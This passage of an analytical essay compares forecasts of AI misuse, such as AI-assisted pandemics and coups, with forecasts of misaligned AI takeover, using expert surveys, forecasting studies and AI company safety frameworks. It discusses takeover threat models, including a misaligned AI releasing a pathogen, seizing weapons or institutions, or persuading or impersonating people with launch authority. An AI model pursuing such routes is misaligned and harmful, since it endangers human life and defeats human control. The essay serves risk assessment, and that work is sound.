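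Even with a perfect definition, the estimates would be very uncertain. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. Putting a few percentage points of risk in the wrong category may not matter much compared with an effect that large.

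### Whether strong defenders explain the low figures

The reasons forecasters have given for their estimates don't support the conclusion that experts accept the aligned-defender argument, even when the estimates are 10% for rogue AI and little or nothing for misuse.

Carlsmith left misuse out because it was outside his subject. Ord wrote in his book that he focused on AI seizing control "because I find it the most plausible existential risk from AI" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). In that passage he compares the risks without explaining why he finds misuse less plausible. His estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics suggests that he doesn't dismiss the threat from people who want to destroy the world.

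Christiano thought extinction less likely than other bad outcomes because he considered the world reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover. He reasoned that nothing outside the world would put things back on track after a takeover. One reader replied that misuse had a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and also thought the world very robust. This belief could reflect confidence in defenders, but it fits equally well with the Friendly World Hypothesis, which doesn't depend on defenders.

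The 2023 essay comes a little closer. It gives catastrophes without loss of control at most a 55% chance of an unrecoverable outcome, compared with up to 80% for loss of control, because humans who still control an AI would probably have "some damage limiting mechanisms in place". But this reasoning is about limiting the damage after a catastrophe has begun, and the essay doesn't consider whether the people in control of the AI might want the damage.

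Carlsmith's report applies the aligned-defender argument to misaligned AI rather than to misuse. He expects a misaligned AI that tried to seize power to face much better detection and defence than existed in 2021, some of it run by AI systems that do behave as people want. This is partly why he doesn't regard a takeover as inevitable, and it lowers his estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. He gives no estimate for misuse, which aligned defenders are supposed to make much less dangerous.

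Forecasters could test how much respondents rely on the argument from aligned defenders by asking each of them twice for the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted pandemic. Respondents would first assume that health agencies have AI at least as good as the attackers', and then that the agencies have only AI from a few years earlier. If a respondent's two answers were nearly the same, their optimism or pessimism about misuse would depend little on aligned defenders.

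## Forecasts of AI-assisted pandemics and their weight in the total

The sect's pandemic is hard to forecast because nothing like it has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since asked people about much smaller epidemics and about how much particular AI abilities and safeguards would change the odds.

### A human-caused epidemic in 2028

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The participants then answered again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*,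 gives the experts' medians. The superforecasters' results were similar.

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team on the test until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

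It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5% a year. People who expected this result in the 2030s may have raised their forecasts partly because they took an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing faster in every way. The volunteers in the Cambridge laboratory also had o3, and it gave them little measurable help. The medians are also hard to reconcile with each other. If half of all non-experts could make a live virus, that would surely be more dangerous than a good test score, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower figure.

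With the safeguards in the last row, AI companies make their models hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They also considered a rule against releasing the most capable models for anyone to download. Without that rule, the safeguards built into the models would be easy to avoid.

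These measures keep the ability away from attackers rather than giving health ministries better AI. The forecast therefore supports Barak's case for prevention, but it is not evidence that defenders would win once a disease was spreading.

### After the laboratory trial

The Institute put a similar question to the 77 people who predicted the results of the Cambridge trial. This version also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage and counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

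These people answered after o3 had passed the virologists' test, and their median was still far below 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups and the two events differ, but it suggests that experts are more alarmed when they imagine AI passing a test than after AI has passed it.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how little AI had helped the volunteers. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately.

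The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the volunteers with AI finished the core tasks and only 5% of the others did, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in completion rates would therefore only about double the estimate, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles that laboratory skill doesn't remove. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

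### How many people one attacker might kill

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups by breaking it into parts: how many people have each level of training, how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

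In this model, AI that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning raises the number who could carry out an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

Righetti's model assumes that, before any effect from AI, biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try to cause a pandemic in a given year as people with an ordinary science or engineering degree. This seems to conflict with Amodei's view that ability and motive tend to exclude each other. But the assumption could hold even if biologists are no more violent than other people, because a biologist who wanted to kill might be more likely to think of using a virus.

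The estimate of deaths matters most for the sect. If an attack becomes an epidemic, Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Even 10 million is one person in 800. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean 80 times as many deaths, and extinction 800 times as many. Righetti's range does not rule out something worse, and AI that helped people discover new viruses would raise the average damage several times over. But most of the risk in this model comes from epidemics that the world would survive.

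### Why these figures don't add to the others

If the 1.5% applied to every year from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one human-caused epidemic in those 75 years would be 1 − 0.985^75, or about 68%. With the 0.3% baseline, it would be about 20%. Either number would make disease look like a much greater danger than unaligned AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10.

The yearly figures can't be compared directly with estimates of existential risk, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills one person in 80,000. COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many in its first two years. Some of these epidemics would also come from laboratory accidents or from attackers who never used AI. To get from the yearly figures to an existential risk, a forecaster would have to remove those cases, estimate how many of the rest would kill a large part of humanity, and then estimate how often humanity would fail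 to recover. The Institute's biological studies include no questions about these steps.

In late 2025, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is nearly 2% a year, six times the Institute's baseline, but their forecast also covers outbreaks among animals and plants.

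### A tenth of humanity

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a disaster closer to the sect's: an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's median estimate of the probability.

| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
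|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% in that scenario, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%.

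The panel didn't say how much of this came from misuse. Some respondents might not have included the sect, because the Institute describes the event both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI", and a pandemic that people start with AI's help fits the first description much better.

Respondents who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. That may be true, but it makes the share of risk attributed to AI a poor measure of how much AI adds to the danger. If everybody uses AI for everything, AI will be involved in nearly all catastrophes even if catastrophes become no more likely.

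The experts were more specific about smaller disasters, which they defined as AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. They put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower, in the same group as transport accidents.

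Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by contrast, reports that almost every AI leader its writers ask in private names a killer pathogen as the AI risk that worries them most. The two reports are compatible, since people can worry most about something they consider improbable. Axios itself calls the scenario plausible but not likely.

The panel also considered a milder scenario related to the officers' coup. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those countries might become democracies again, so this figure can't be used as an estimate of the risk of permanent domination, just as a forecast of 100,000 deaths can't be used as an estimate of the risk of extinction.

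### Whether biology could be half of AI risk

A user of the EA Forum asked how much of AI risk consists of AI helping to cause a pandemic. The user had noticed that Metaculus forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe added up to 132%, and wondered whether the extra 32 points came from catastrophes counted under two causes. If about half of the 27% for biology was also counted under AI, almost half of AI risk would be biological.

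The user thought that figure was suspiciously high, and there is little evidence for it. Different people answered each question, which could produce the excess without any overlap. The reasoning also implied that almost all AI risk overlapped with some other danger.

Replies put the overlap anywhere from nearly all to very little. One participant put it close to 100% for the near and medium term, because disease seemed the only way an AI would have a decent chance of causing human extinction. This participant thought advanced nanotechnology was at least 60 years away and said that nuclear weapons need people to launch them. Another user suggested that an AI might persuade someone with launch access or impersonate their commander. The first participant considered the nuclear route difficult but thought a false warning of an incoming attack was the most likely way it could work.

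A participant who works on biological risk strongly disagreed, arguing that few groups have the skill to use AI for this purpose, that biology is hard, and that the same tools speed up defence. They found it very implausible that attackers with near-term AI would make something ten times worse than natural diseases. They thought a hostile superintelligence might well be able to kill everyone later, but would have so many ways to do it that protecting people from one of them would hardly matter. A third reply compared this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, who can be expected to win even though nobody can predict his moves.

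Much of this disagreement comes from asking about the weapon and the culprit at the same time.

| | Through disease | By other means |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing AI | The sect's pandemic | The officers' coup |
| Misaligned AI | An AI releases a pathogen to weaken its opponents | An AI takes control of weapons or institutions |

Biology's share of AI risk is the total of the disease column, while misuse's share is the total of the top row. The participant who said nearly 100% was mainly thinking about an AI trying to kill everyone. Even if that answer were right, we couldn't infer from it how often a group like the sect would succeed.

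Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, relying largely on a colleague for the biological numbers. When a reader asked which figure covered AI-assisted pandemics, she guessed that the biological one included people who use AI to make worse weapons and release them, deliberately or by accident, but not misaligned AI that uses a disease to take over. Even if every biological catastrophe involved AI and was moved to the AI total, these AI-assisted pandemics would make up only 3% (1 out of 31) to 13% (3 out of 23) of that total.

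That is far below half, partly because the estimates cover different events. The Metaculus questions were about disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, whereas Cotra was estimating existential risk. A pandemic is much more likely to kill that many people than to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad objected in the same discussion that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology, and Cotra's colleague replied with the example of mirror life.

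Another argument on the forum tries to show that AI risk is more than ten times biological risk. It has three premises:

1. An accidental biological catastrophe that ends humanity is much less likely than a deliberate one.
2. A deliberate existential catastrophe through AI is at least as likely as a deliberate one through biology.
3. More than 90% of existential risk from AI comes from accidents, which here include misaligned AI.

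If deliberate AI catastrophes are under a tenth of AI risk, and deliberate biological catastrophes are no more likely than deliberate AI ones, biology as a whole comes to about a tenth of AI risk or less. This conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Once attackers routinely use AI to design diseases, the same pandemic counts as both a deliberate AI catastrophe and a deliberate biological one, so the premise becomes true almost by definition.

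One reply to this argument is that timing matters too. Suppose dangerous AI and dangerous biotechnology are equally likely to come first, and that AI would be 95% likely to end humanity if it did, and biotechnology 50% likely. Then AI accounts for 47.5 percentage points of risk and biotechnology for 25, a ratio of about two to one.

Biological risk may also be lowest in the same futures in which takeover risk is highest. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will speed up biology in general, so the knowledge needed to create an extinction-level disease will arrive sooner even if every model refuses to help attackers. The danger would then last until AI controlled enough of the world to stop anyone from using that knowledge. If AI gained that control quickly, people would have less time to cause a pandemic, but also less time to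 make sure the AI is aligned.

This directly challenges the aligned-defender argument, because it implies that aligned AI would protect people from plagues only by taking over much of society. Readers objected that, in the essay, AI speeds up research but not the institutions that manage it. One suggested that governments could steer AI towards spotting hazards and monitoring dangerous supplies, which might gain a lot of time without giving AI control of everything else. That seems right for a disease that takes months of visible work to make, but much less certain for one that somebody could make at home.

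### Thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies have to make release decisions before anyone settles these questions. Their published policies mostly describe which model capabilities require stronger safeguards, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a High model, and also to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical one. OpenAI (2026) says this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

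According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and "immediate or irreversible". An epidemic can therefore meet the last condition by being immediate, even if the world would certainly recover from it.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks separately from cybersecurity and from AI that improves itself. It also has research categories, including AI that undermines safeguards. The sect falls under biological and chemical risks, and a misaligned AI would fall under several of the other categories, but the officers don't clearly fit any of them.

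Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by AI, and automated research. When a model reaches a weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to filters, access controls and security measures whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but promises only to strive for this itself. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

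The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It gives no overall probability for either.

Righetti's study links the two approaches. If AI coached people in both laboratory work and planning, the study's risk model implies about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. So a company could be right to put an AI model in a dangerous category even if it added almost nothing to the risk of extinction, and a "High" rating for biology is not evidence that the company expects the sect to succeed.

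These thresholds also focus on particular attackers. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who contributed to the international report, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field has been too fixated on whether AI helps novices. If he is right, a company might base its safeguards on a test that doesn't cover more capable groups.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as less serious, calling it "relatively low-stakes" for models that a company runs itself, because small misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is weaker for a contagious disease, because the first successful release could be the catastrophe.

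### Dividing an invented total

A forecaster who wants to know how much of AI risk comes from misuse has to supply the missing probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that she believes the following about this century:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over permanently | 10% |
| People use AI to take over permanently | 3% |
| Misusers cause a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 4% |

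She also thinks humanity would fail to recover from 2.5% of such pandemics, so the existential risk from them is 4% × 2.5%, or 0.1%. The share of AI risk she attributes to misuse depends on how she counts the pandemic.

| How she counts the pandemic | Misuse | All AI risk | Misuse as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under biology, so not at all | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| Under AI, irreversible cases only | 3.1% | 13.1% | 24% |
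| Under AI, every case | 7% | 17% | 41% |

She holds the same beliefs about the world in every row.

These sums treat the three events as if no more than one could happen, although a pandemic might come before a takeover or be part of one. If the events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 16.2% instead of 17%. If biological risk is lowest where takeover risk is highest, the events aren't independent, and the right figure would be between 16.2% and 17%.

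The middle row also depends on the recovery estimate, on which forecasters differ widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians from the 2022 tournament for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity at 0.8% and the chance of extinction at 0.01%, a ratio of 80 to 1. Biology experts put them at 3% and 1%, a ratio of 3 to 1. Dividing one median by another is crude, and extinction excludes permanent collapse, but the ratios show roughly how far the forecasts differ.

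| Share of pandemics with no recovery | Existential risk from them | Misuse as a share of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25%, the superforecasters' ratio | 0.05% | 23% |
| 2.5%, as above | 0.1% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 33%, the experts' ratio | 1.3% | 30% |
| 100% | 4% | 41% |

Using the experts' ratio instead of the superforecasters' makes an irreversible pandemic about 27 times as likely, but it raises misuse's share of AI risk by only seven percentage points, because the two kinds of takeover make up most of the total. With these numbers, misuse can't reach half of AI risk even if humanity never recovers from any such pandemic. Reaching half would require a 7% existential risk from pandemics, but the chance that one occurs is only 4%.

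The best count depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for air filters should count every case, since a 4% chance of at least 800 million deaths means at least 32 million expected deaths, most of them in disasters that humanity survives. The 0.1% is the better figure for comparing threats to humanity's entire future.

The 41% is also flawed because it includes recoverable pandemics but not recoverable takeovers, such as an AI that kills a tenth of humanity before people shut it down. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* counts recoverable catastrophes both with and without loss of control. It estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at 5.7% with loss of control and 6.0% without, and the risk of recoverable catastrophe at 3.3% with loss of control and 10.9% without. Catastrophes without loss of control, which in that essay include wars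 as well as pandemics, make up 51% of the existential risk and 65% of the total risk.
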